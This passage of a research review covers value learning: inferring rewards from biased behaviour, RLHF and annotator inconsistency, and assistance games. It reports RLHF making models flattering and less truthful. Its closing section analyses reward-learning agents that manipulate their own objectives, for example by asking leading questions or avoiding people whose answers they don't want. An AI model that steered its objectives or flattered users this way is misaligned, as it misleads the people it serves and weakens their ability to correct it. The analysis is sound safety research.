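| Planner and rewards learned together, near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planning method, near-optimal person assumed | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Without the near-optimal start, the algorithm inferred almost worthless rewards, yet it predicted the demonstrators' actions better than any other method, even after the walls had moved. The exact planner inferred nearly perfect rewards for the optimal demonstrator but made the worst predictions. High prediction scores were difficult for every method because several moves are often equally good in these grids. A researcher who could check only the predictions would have chosen the method with the almost worthless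 rewards, which is strong evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises in practice.

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the biases helps, but that the benefit is much smaller than the loss in accuracy from using a neural network as a planner. Their results are more favourable to learning the planner than this conclusion suggests. The conclusion is fair for demonstrators without noise, from whom the exact planner recovered between 87.5% and 98.9% of the reward. But the exact planner recovered only 8.7% from the demonstrator that was optimal apart from Boltzmann noise, and on average it did worse than both of the successful learning methods.

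This is harder to do with people, because the version with known rewards needs thousands of tasks in which somebody already knows what the person wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that experimenters can't simply collect such tasks by asking volunteers for examples of behaviour together with the reward behind it, because they would still have to infer the rewards from what the volunteers did or said. If their assumptions about the volunteers' biases were wrong, they would be wrong about the true preferences and wouldn't find out. Chan and colleagues therefore also used simulated people.

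More recent work gets better results by relying more heavily on known rewards. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) leave out the planner and train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour. Their main experiments used 1,280 simulated robot-arm tasks. For each task, the simulator supplied the network with 100 demonstrations and the true reward at 10,000 randomly chosen states. On the grids of Shah and colleagues, a version of the method came close to the maximum score with every type of demonstrator.

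Some of the scripted demonstrations were very poor. In one set, the arm was supposed to pick up an object and move it to a goal, but it only reached towards the goal without touching the object. A policy trained on the inferred reward still covered 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for a policy trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods made no progress. In another set, the arm moved steadily to a wrong position, in the extreme case the mirror image of the right one. The network learned to correct for this too, because each goal still produced a distinct behaviour.

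The mirror-image arm resembles the program that hates B and goes there. Schwarzer and colleagues succeed with it because the training data show which way to read the behaviour, information that Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour lacks. They prove that with unlimited data their method makes the best possible use of the observed behaviour, provided that the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour. For people, this condition means that they make the same kinds of mistakes in tasks where nobody knows what they want as in tasks where somebody does. Shah and colleagues made a similar assumption and called it strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. The assumption is least plausible for the decisions that matter most to value learning, because those differ most from any task with a known reward.

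The method also needs a lot of labelled data for difficult tasks. When the arm circled a wrong position, policies for picking up and placing objects covered 78% of the distance after training on the full dataset, but only 2% after training on 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each. When the labelled states missed part of the space that a policy later explored, the inferred reward sometimes had a false peak there, which the policy exploited.

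### Mistakes as evidence

If the planner is known, some mistakes make preferences easier to infer. An observer could infer the size of the noisy two-state program's preference, but only the direction of the flawless one's. Chan and colleagues found that many systematic biases also make inference easier.

One study simulated people with eight types of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and the illusion of control, by changing one part of the calculation that a rational agent uses to plan. Each simulated person acted in 20 random worlds with ten states and 64 possible reward functions. An observer who knew the person's bias exactly used Bayes' rule to infer the reward function from up to 30 steps of behaviour. For every bias except the study's version of loss aversion, the observer learned more about the reward at some strength of the bias than it did from a perfectly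 rational person.

In a driving simulation, a short-sighted driver drove worse than one who planned further ahead, but revealed more about its preferences. The driver had to merge into traffic and had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much speed counted. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead also merged normally under some of the rewards, but tried to overtake by going off the road when speed counted enough. This gave the observer 0.696 units of information out of a possible 1.386, or about half.

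The benefit disappears if the observer assumes the wrong bias. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat systematically biased people as merely Boltzmann-noisy, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. The observer assumes the person considered both and concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

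An approximate model of the person's bias was often good enough. Observers who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually did better than those who assumed Boltzmann noise, and so did observers who confused two kinds of short-sightedness. This is encouraging, because psychologists know more about the types of mistakes people make than about the exact size of those mistakes in one person. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. If people could follow that instruction reliably, it would provide evidence about the planner that didn't come from the behaviour itself.

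*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reports a related result for single decisions between two options, where the aim is to learn how someone weighs one type of error against another. Suppose a doctor decides whether to treat patients for an illness. Her decisions about borderline patients show how she compares a missed case with an unnecessary treatment, but her decisions wouldn't show this if she were always certain who had the illness. The paper proves that preferences are easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain, and that uncertain decisions can identify them exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

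### What a slightly wrong planner costs

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of how people plan, so it matters how quickly small errors in that model become large errors in the inferred reward. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Schwarzer and colleagues summarise the result as showing that assuming the wrong model of how people plan almost always produces the wrong reward function. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will still identify the optimal policies, given enough data, but only if the person takes the best actions most often.

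This condition fails whenever a bias is strong enough to outweigh the person's preference most of the time. Suppose somebody in the two-state world values B 2.44 more than A, but out of habit heads for B only 40% of the time. An observer who assumes a rationality parameter of 1 calculates ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, divides by 0.9 and infers a gap of −0.45. The observer concludes that this person prefers A, and further observation will only increase the observer's confidence. Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit.

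In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first show that the inferred reward can be very wrong even when the assumed planner is very close to the real one. This result holds for any problem with continuous actions, such as steering, and any set of recorded actions. However small an error one allows in the planner, there is a possible person who differs from the assumed planner by less than that, who is likely to produce those recordings, and whose true reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared distance between them exceeds half of its largest possible value.

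To build this person, Hong and colleagues change the assumed planner only at the exact actions in the recordings. They can make a steering angle of 12.07 degrees far more likely than 12.06 or 12.08 without changing the planner much overall, because such a narrow spike contains very little probability. But if the recorded angle is exactly 12.07, the spike dominates the inference. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist in practice, which seems right, since real people aren't biased towards the exact actions that somebody later records.

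Their second result excludes cases like this with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less likely must not become more likely again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. If both the real and the assumed planner meet the condition, then

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π\* ‖ π̃)],

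where θ\* and θ̃ are the numbers that define the true and the inferred reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the nematode model. Here it measures how far the person's real policy π\* departs from the policy π̃ that the assumed planner would produce with the person's true reward. The constant c measures how strongly the condition holds.

If c is 0.5 and the divergence averages 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, so the inferred reward will typically be within about 0.2 of the true one. Any improvement in the planner lowers this limit, although halving the error requires reducing the divergence to a quarter. If c is only 0.01, the same divergence allows a squared error of 2, and a limit that loose may be useless. Hong and colleagues also assume that perfect knowledge of the planner would identify a single reward, and they give a simple navigation problem in which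 log-concavity fails. But in their experiments with grid worlds and the video game Lunar Lander, using simulated biases and recordings of real players, small errors in the planner did not lead to large errors in the reward.

Hong and colleagues point out that in some environments, a small difference between the true and inferred rewards can greatly worsen a system's performance. They also note that no bound on performance is possible without knowing something about the environment where the system will use the reward.

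*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how well learned rewards transfer to new environments when the expert is only slightly mistaken. If the observer misjudges only how random the expert is, the inferred reward is wrong only in scale, as with the two-state program. If the expert is slightly wrong about the goal, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert does. This is a good guarantee for teaching a skill, but in value learning it means that the system acquires the person's mistakes along with their values.

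People also learn, so their mistakes change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier attempts to model human error treat the person's policy as fixed, and studies how to infer preferences from someone who is still learning. Somebody new to a city will eat at several restaurants they turn out to dislike, and a model with a fixed policy would treat those visits as evidence that the person likes the restaurants.

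All the guarantees for small errors apply only if the assumed planner is nearly right, which is difficult to confirm for a real person. The divergence in Hong and colleagues' bound compares what a person does with what the assumed planner would do given that person's true reward. Researchers can calculate it in a simulation because they chose the reward. With a real person, they would need to know the reward before they could tell how far to trust the planner they are using to find it. Comparing the person's behaviour with the planner's predictions under the inferred reward doesn't solve this problem, because the planner that reverses every sign would pass that test perfectly.

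## People who answer the system's comparison questions

An observer who sees the graduate student miss the deadline has to guess whether the student wanted to miss it, unless the observer can ask. Question-answering methods learn what a person wants from their answers to the system's questions. The best-known version shows the person two outcomes and asks which is better.

### From answers to a reward

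A system that asks questions can choose what to compare, including hypothetical situations. Suppose Ana's travel assistant shows her two commutes, one by bicycle and one by taxi, and she picks the bicycle. An assistant that had only watched her take the bus for a hundred mornings could not have learned that she would choose the bicycle over the taxi.

The method has four steps.

1. The system shows the person two outcomes, such as two video clips or two pieces of text.
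2. The person picks one.
3. The system adjusts a reward model until its scores predict the person's picks as well as possible.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to produce outcomes that score highly.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores to picks. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

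where R₁ and R₂ are the scores of the two outcomes. This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and a rationality parameter of 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. If the first outcome scores 1 higher, the person picks it with probability 2.72/(2.72 + 1), or 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2.20 gives 90%.

Suppose the person sees the same kind of pair 100 times and picks the first outcome 73 times. The system measures how badly a reward model fits by adding up −ln P over all the picks, where P is the probability the model gave to each one. A reward difference of 1 between the outcomes gives a total of 58. A difference of 3 gives 86, because the model then gives the first outcome a 95% probability, and each of the 27 contrary picks adds a large penalty. The fitted difference is therefore close to 1. If the person picked the first outcome every time, the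 fitted difference would grow without limit, so here too the system infers the size of the preference from the person's inconsistency.

### Backflips from 900 comparisons

Researchers had learned rewards from rankings and ratings for years, mostly on small problems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the approach work with large neural networks. Their reward model averaged the predictions of three networks. During training, the system picked pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's recent behaviour, favouring pairs on which the three networks disagreed. A person could prefer either clip, call them equal or decline to compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds.

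| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, but no progress past the first level of Qbert |
| A simulated robot doing backflips | 900 | Consistent backflips, landing upright |
| A simulated robot moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
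| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Level for much of the time, with confusion when the background changed |

For the first two rows, the true reward was in the code, so the researchers could score the agent against it. The last three behaviours had no reward function, and the researchers both answered the questions and judged the results themselves. This check is good enough for a backflip, which anyone can recognise, but it is not independent of the answers.

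Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, a figure they chose themselves. With this assumption, the predicted probability that the person prefers the higher-reward option never exceeds 95%, however large the difference in reward, and a difference of 1 gives 71% instead of 73%. They added this simple adjustment because people sometimes make errors even when the right answer is obvious, whereas under the plain formula the error rate approaches zero as the difference grows.

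The formula also assumes that people judge a clip by the total reward inside it, but they may judge it by where it is heading. Suppose a person shares the reward of the noisy two-state program, which gets 2.44 for each step in B and nothing in A. The person compares two one-step clips that start in A. In one the program stays, and in the other it moves to B. Neither clip contains any reward, so the formula predicts an even split, but a person who thinks about the next step will favour the move. If they pick it 90% of the time, the fitted model will score moving 2.20 higher than staying, although the person only wants the program to be in B.

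Something similar seems to have happened in Enduro, where people tended to favour any progress towards passing another car. This helped the agent do better than one trained on the game's own reward, but the learned reward was an inaccurate measure of what players are scored on.

The timing of the questions also mattered. In a test with computer-generated answers, Christiano and colleagues asked all the questions at the start, when the agent was still bad at the task. On Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played the same endless rally. The reward model had learned nothing about such rallies from the early clips.

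### The same method in language models

For a language model, the two outcomes are usually two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks one. This is the RLHF procedure that Joselowitz and colleagues tried to reverse. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls it the dominant way to align large language models with human values.

Some researchers argue that comparisons and ratings by people remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. They acknowledge that human feedback could play a smaller role as developers turn to synthetic supervision and to rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a calculation is right. Language models also increasingly replace human evaluators. This saves money, but a model's choice is at best a prediction of what a person would have chosen, and someone still has to check it against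 people's actual choices.

### What a question needs from the person

IRL needs a model of how the subject plans and acts, while comparison questions need a subject who understands them, can judge the options, and answers sincerely. A subject may suit one method but not the other.

A nematode comes closer to meeting the first condition. Yamaguchi and colleagues could describe its crawling as drift plus steering and predict its movements reasonably well, regardless of what the steering was for. But no one can show a worm two recordings and ask which it would rather have been in. The Y-chip gave the worm a choice between two streams of bacteria, but this was a different kind of question because the worm got to eat whatever it chose, whereas Ana can compare two commutes without taking either.

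People often find it easier to compare outcomes than to demonstrate how to reach them. Someone who could never steer a robot through a backflip can tell a good one from a bad one. The graduate student can say that finishing on time is better than missing the deadline, and nobody needs to know how the student makes plans, because the student compares only finished outcomes and the system does the planning.

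This advantage depends on what the system asks people to compare. If it asks the student to choose between starting today and starting next week, the student has to predict how long the work will take, and the optimism that caused the missed deadline will also affect the answer. Interpreting a choice between plans therefore requires nearly as much knowledge of the person's mistakes as interpreting a demonstration. Some outcomes are also too complicated for a person to judge even when they are finished.

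Asking comparison questions also adds the requirement that people answer sincerely. An annotator who clicks carelessly usually loses nothing, whereas a shopper who picks the wrong fruit is left with it. An annotator may also give the answer they think the researcher wants.

### Whether an answer is its own ground truth

A person's answer to a comparison question may still need checking, even though that person seems to be the best authority on what they want. If it needed no check, the problem of ground truth would not arise for anyone who can answer questions.

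Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a good reason to doubt this. They show that answers and demonstrations fit the same model. In both cases a person chooses an option c from a set C, with probability

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ_c′ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

where r is the reward, β is the rationality parameter, the sum runs over all the options in C, and ψ(c) is the behaviour that option c stands for. In a comparison, C contains the two clips on the screen. In a demonstration, C contains everything the person could have done.

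In this model, comparison questions have one advantage over demonstrations because they specify exactly which options the person had. With a demonstration, the system has to infer the options. If Ana has never heard of the new tram line, an observer who includes the tram among her options will wrongly conclude that she dislikes trams.

A comparison can reveal less about what a person wants than a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues use the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. If the person chooses a path around the rug over a path across it, the choice shows that they want the rug left alone, but it shows nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. A single demonstration shows both that the person wants the rug left alone and that they want the robot to reach the goal, since they could have stopped anywhere else.

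Learning from answers and learning from actions both require β and the assumption that people tend to choose what they prefer. Without that assumption, a reversed planner, which chooses what the person least prefers, could produce the same answers and actions. Answers are a form of behaviour, so interpreting them requires a model of the person.

According to Jeon and colleagues, experiments have found that people praise and punish relative to what they expected. For example, a trainer might praise a beginner for a clumsy attempt but not praise an expert for the same attempt. A system that treats "good" and "bad" as +1 and −1 can therefore misread the trainer. Jeon and colleagues suggest reading a punishment as a comparison, in which the trainer would have preferred the behaviour they expected to the behaviour they saw.

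A language model could ask its user an open question, such as "What should I be careful about?", instead of offering two options, and the user might mention something the designers hadn't thought of. The system also has to interpret this kind of answer. Jeon and colleagues consider the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot that stands still forever obeys it perfectly, but we know the speaker didn't mean that, because a speaker who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. The system can draw that conclusion only if it considers what else the speaker could have said, and an open question allows an enormous number of answers.

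Whether an answer can serve as ground truth also depends on how developers use it. Ana's answer about the taxi is a good, independent check on a reward that an observer inferred from what she does in the mornings. If developers fit a reward model to her answer, they can't also use it to check that model.

Answers have a practical advantage over most other behaviour because a researcher can test them by asking the same question again, rewording it, giving the person time to think, or asking somebody else.

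### Asking the same person twice

Ghafouri and colleagues ran the first two of these tests on existing data. Most datasets can't be used for this because nobody rated the same item twice. They found two exceptions, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people gave ratings on a 100-point scale. They looked for pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points.

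In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, 36% of 673 pairs were inconsistent, but this overstates the problem because the prompts in more than half of the pairs differed in harm. Among the 281 pairs whose prompts meant the same thing, 29% had ratings more than 15 points apart. One person rated two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

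The researchers then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which the prompt and reply were identical but the ratings differed by 15 to 90 points. They attributed 25 to "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for answers with no opinion behind them, and another 14 to preferences that people make up on the spot. One annotator rated a neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

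This is a more serious problem for value learning than ordinary noise. The Bradley–Terry formula treats inconsistent answers as a sign that the person only slightly prefers one outcome. That is reasonable in the Kanye case, but in the "Hello" case there may have been no preference to measure.

These results come from ratings and may not hold for comparisons. Someone who rates a greeting at 10 one day and 100 the next might still pick the better of two greetings every time. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because they had found that people gave them more consistently than scores. We can't tell from the ratings how often people reverse a pick between two answers on a question of values.

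Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. This may be right, but people who give mostly high ratings have less room to vary, and a person who rated every prompt at 100 would be perfectly consistent without distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. Consistency suggests that an answer reflects something stable in the person, but it does not show that the answer is correct. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering annotators by consistency produces better reward models.

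### Asking different people

Annotators can have identical values and still show low agreement. Suppose two annotators have exactly the same preferences and score one answer 1 point higher than the other. By the formula, each picks the higher-scored answer 73% of the time, so they agree on only 61% of such questions (0.73² + 0.27²).

If 73 of 100 annotators pick the first of two answers, everybody may slightly prefer it, or 73 people may strongly prefer it while 27 strongly prefer the other. The fitted reward model is the same in both cases. Asking the same people again would distinguish the cases, because many people would change their answers in the first case and hardly anyone would in the second. The usual practice of asking each person only once loses this information.

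*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 overview of the field, lists several reasons annotators differ, including culture, expertise, tiredness and interface design. It adds that some tasks have no single correct preference, because one user wants a detailed answer that another finds too long. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) likewise objects to treating all disagreement as error, and cites earlier work in which majority voting under-represented some social groups. A developer who fits one reward to everybody's answers has to decide, if only by default, how much each person's preferences count.

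People can also give the same answer while interpreting the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Asking each of them again won't reveal the difference, because both will answer consistently.

### People like to hear that they are right

People's answers may be stable and sincere but still lead a system astray, as when they favor flattery. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues of a set of human comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic. Annotators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model to satisfy reward models fitted to such data sometimes made it less truthful and more agreeable. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the update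 had made the model too flattering.

A slight bias in annotators' choices can have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose annotators pick an agreeable answer over a truthful one 55% of the time. The fitted difference in reward is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If the original model gives each answer equally often, and the penalty for moving away from it has a strength of 0.1, the odds of the agreeable answer at the optimum are exp(0.20/0.1) to 1, so the trained model gives it 88% of the time.

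*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that flattery increases if flattering answers are over-represented among the original model's high-reward answers. It also derives a correction that selects, from the policies that flatter no more than the original model, the one closest to the usual result of training. To apply it, a developer needs a way to recognise flattery that doesn't rely on the annotators' picks.

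Many annotators who pick the agreeable answer would presumably choose differently if they knew it was false. A reward model that learns from their choices to favor agreement may therefore not have learned their values correctly. A developer can get closer to their considered answers by telling annotators the facts and asking again, but this takes longer than recording a quick click.

### How accurate reward models are

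Developers test reward models on comparisons that they kept out of training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that existing models score around 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, a 2025 benchmark, than on the original RewardBench. Much of the drop could come from the format. In the original, the reward model chooses between two answers, while in the new version, as *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes it, the model mostly picks the best of four. If a model ranks the best answer above any one rival 90% of the time, with independent errors, it will rank it above all three rivals only 73% of the time (0.9³), a drop of 17 points with no change in its accuracy on pairs.

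Benchmarks also differ in how they define a correct answer. PPE Preference contains 16,038 pairs of answers that people compared, so a high score means that the reward model predicts which answer people chose. JudgeBench has 620 pairs in which one answer is factually or logically correct, regardless of what annotators like. It can therefore detect a reward model that scores pleasant but wrong answers higher, but no comparable set of correct answers exists for questions of value.

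Even an accurate reward model may train a bad policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that high accuracy on a benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for good results in RLHF. Its scores are a good guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several finished answers, but a worse guide to the results of reinforcement learning, which also depend on the details of training. One likely reason is that training produces answers unlike any the annotators compared, as with the endless rallies in Pong.

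### Combining answers with demonstrations

Since answers and demonstrations fit the same model, a system can learn from both. Jeon and colleagues simulated a system that always requested whichever kind of evidence was expected to be most informative. Demonstrations were best at first, when the system had little information, and comparisons were better later for settling the details. Borja Ibarz and colleagues had already used demonstrations first and then comparisons for Atari games in 2018. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), they also assumed that people always prefer a human's play to the agent's, which is no longer reasonable once the agent plays better than the human.

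Another way to combine demonstrations and comparisons is to ask people to rank the demonstrations. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) did this to avoid the slowest part of Bayesian IRL, working out the optimal policy, which can take hours or days for a video game. With ranked demonstrations, the system only has to add up the reward along each recording and apply the Bradley–Terry formula. After training a network to summarise the screen in a few features, Brown and colleagues could sample 100,000 reward functions in five minutes on a laptop. The demonstrator need not have played well, as long as the ranking is right.

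*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to learn what each value means and IRL to learn how much an agent cares about it. Suppose a city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability scores the routes at −5.6 and −5.4, and so takes the motorway. It makes sense to learn the meanings and the weights separately, because people may well agree on which route is more sustainable while disagreeing on how much that matters.

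The tests were entirely simulated. The researchers computed the comparisons from known rewards, and each comparison gave the exact strength of the preference, not just which option was preferred. In the first test, firefighters in a burning building weighed professional caution against saving lives at any cost. The method recovered every agent's weights on these two values to within 0.002.

In the second, drivers crossed part of Shanghai's road network, weighing fuel, comfort and travel time. The method reproduced their routes perfectly but got some of the weights wrong. For a driver with weights of 0 on fuel, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on time, it inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fast roads also save fuel in this network, so different weights lead to the same routes. The drivers also always took their best route, while the firefighters chose with some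 randomness, and this difference probably mattered too.

In a city where the fastest roads burn the most fuel, a car that used the inferred weights would take slower roads to save fuel that its owner doesn't care about. Watching more trips through the original network wouldn't correct this mistake, but the system might correct it by asking the driver to choose between two equally fast and comfortable trips that use different amounts of fuel. The real driver would be indifferent, while a driver with the inferred weights would prefer the trip that uses less.

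## Questions a person cannot judge alone, or that the system can steer

A car that could ask its driver about fuel would also have to decide when a question is worth the interruption. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats this decision as part of a game played by a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. Researchers now call these assistance games.

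Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think running ordinary IRL and optimising the result is not enough. A robot that watched someone fetch coffee every morning might try to get coffee for itself, although designers can easily prevent this by having it maximise the person's reward. A harder problem is that IRL assumes people act as if nobody were watching. Someone who knows a robot is learning from them may do better to explain each step or show it where the spare coffee is.

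### Watching, asking and acting

Before the first move, chance picks a starting state and a parameter θ, which stands for everything that matters about the person's goal. Both players know the probabilities, but only the person sees θ, and it never changes. At each step both players see the state s, the person takes an action a^H and the robot takes an action a^R. They try to maximise the same quantity,

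E[Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; θ)].

θ is a part of the state that is hidden from the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's current probabilities for θ, not on the whole history.

The assistant decides when to ask by comparing expected values, without a separate rule for asking. Suppose Ana's assistant is 70% sure that she would rather cycle than take a taxi. The right choice is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and waking her to ask subtracts 1. Acting at once is worth 7 on average and asking is worth 9, so the assistant should ask. If it were 95% sure, acting would be worth 9.5 and it should let her sleep. If it could wait to see whether she puts on her cycling shoes, and waiting subtracted 0.5, then waiting would be worth 9.5 however unsure it was.

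The person's best behaviour changes too. In an example by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person can make two items, and then a robot can make either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth slightly more than one of each, 1.02 against 1. But if the person makes two staples, a robot that expects an expert to do what is immediately best will conclude that θ is between 0 and 0.5. It will act on the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, at a loss of 0.02, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

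An observer who took the mixed pair as an ordinary expert demonstration would infer that θ is exactly 0.5. This inference is slightly wrong but leads to the better outcome. A robot therefore needs to know whether the person is teaching or just doing the task, and its model of the person can get this wrong too.

### Building houses with an assistant

Assistance games were hard to solve at first. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found an exponentially faster method that also does not assume the person is rational, but most experiments still had around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Their assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, but the assistant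 cannot see the plan. Both players gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose 1 for each mistake.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, since an assistant that doesn't know the plan usually loses points by placing a block. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions and chooses the one with the best expected score.

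Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a simulated person. They tried models that maximise reward, including one that is approximately Boltzmann-rational, but these predicted real players badly and produced the worst assistants. The model they chose combined planning with imitation of five people, recorded over 18 sessions. This simulated person took 245 building actions per house when working alone and 179 with the AssistanceZero assistant, which built 26% of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built only 3%, and the simulated person still took 241 actions.

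Sixteen real participants then built houses under each condition. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. When AssistanceZero built walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

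This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from actions and corrections. But Laidlaw and colleagues assigned each participant a house to build, shown as a transparent blueprint, and could check every block against it. The set-up does not cover someone who is still deciding what kind of house they want, because the goal θ has to exist before the game starts.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He said that building current AI systems as solutions to assistance games would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk, because current methods could not track uncertainty about goals well enough in systems capable enough to be a threat.

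### When a leading question pays

A system that learns its objective while pursuing it may have an incentive to influence what it learns. Suppose Ana's assistant asks whether she wants a quiet journey or a fast one, and takes her answer as its objective. Quiet journeys are hard to find, so the assistant can score at most 2 if she says "quiet", but 10 if she says "fast". A neutral question gets each answer half the time, so its expected score is 6. A leading question, such as "You'll want to get there quickly, won't you?", always gets the answer "fast", so its expected score is 10. An assistant that maximises its expected score will ask the leading question, even if Ana would have answered "quiet" to the neutral one.

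Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse this problem in general. They describe a learning process as a rule P(R|h) that gives the probability of each reward function R after a history h of actions and observations. The value of a policy π is then

V(π) = Σ_h P(h|π) Σ_R P(R|h) R(h).

The policy affects this value by changing how well the system does on a given reward function, as it should, but it can also do so by changing which reward function the system ends up with.

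A learning process is *unriggable* if no policy can change the average reward function that the system expects to learn. Ana's assistant fails this test because the neutral question produces, on average, an equal mixture of the two objectives, while the leading question produces speed alone.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the world that the system can discover but not change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour a chess program plays, and the program is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can flip a switch so that it will be rewarded if the other colour wins. The process is unriggable because white and black are equally likely to be the rewarded colour whether or not the program flips the switch. But the program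 will flip it, because it will then be rewarded for losing, which is much easier to do on purpose than winning.

Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents in a small grid to show what can go wrong. An agent could collect money, worth 10 if its correct career was banking, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if it was medicine. It learned which career was correct by asking a parent, and each step lowered its score by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided them. Without an answer, its objective remained an even mixture of the two careers, so it took the money and scored 4.9 by its own measure. By the correct measure it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9. In another test, the mother was certain to say "banker", which was correct. The agent still went to ask her before taking the money and scored 9.5 instead of 9.9, even though the detour lowered its score under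 both the banking and the medicine rewards.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy based on what would have happened without the system. A system told to maximise whatever reward somebody writes on a note in an hour's time could write the note itself. If the instruction refers instead to what the person would have written had nobody turned the system on, the system learns nothing about its reward from a forged note. But this remedy makes it harder for people to correct the system later. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable.

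### Do assistance games have this problem?

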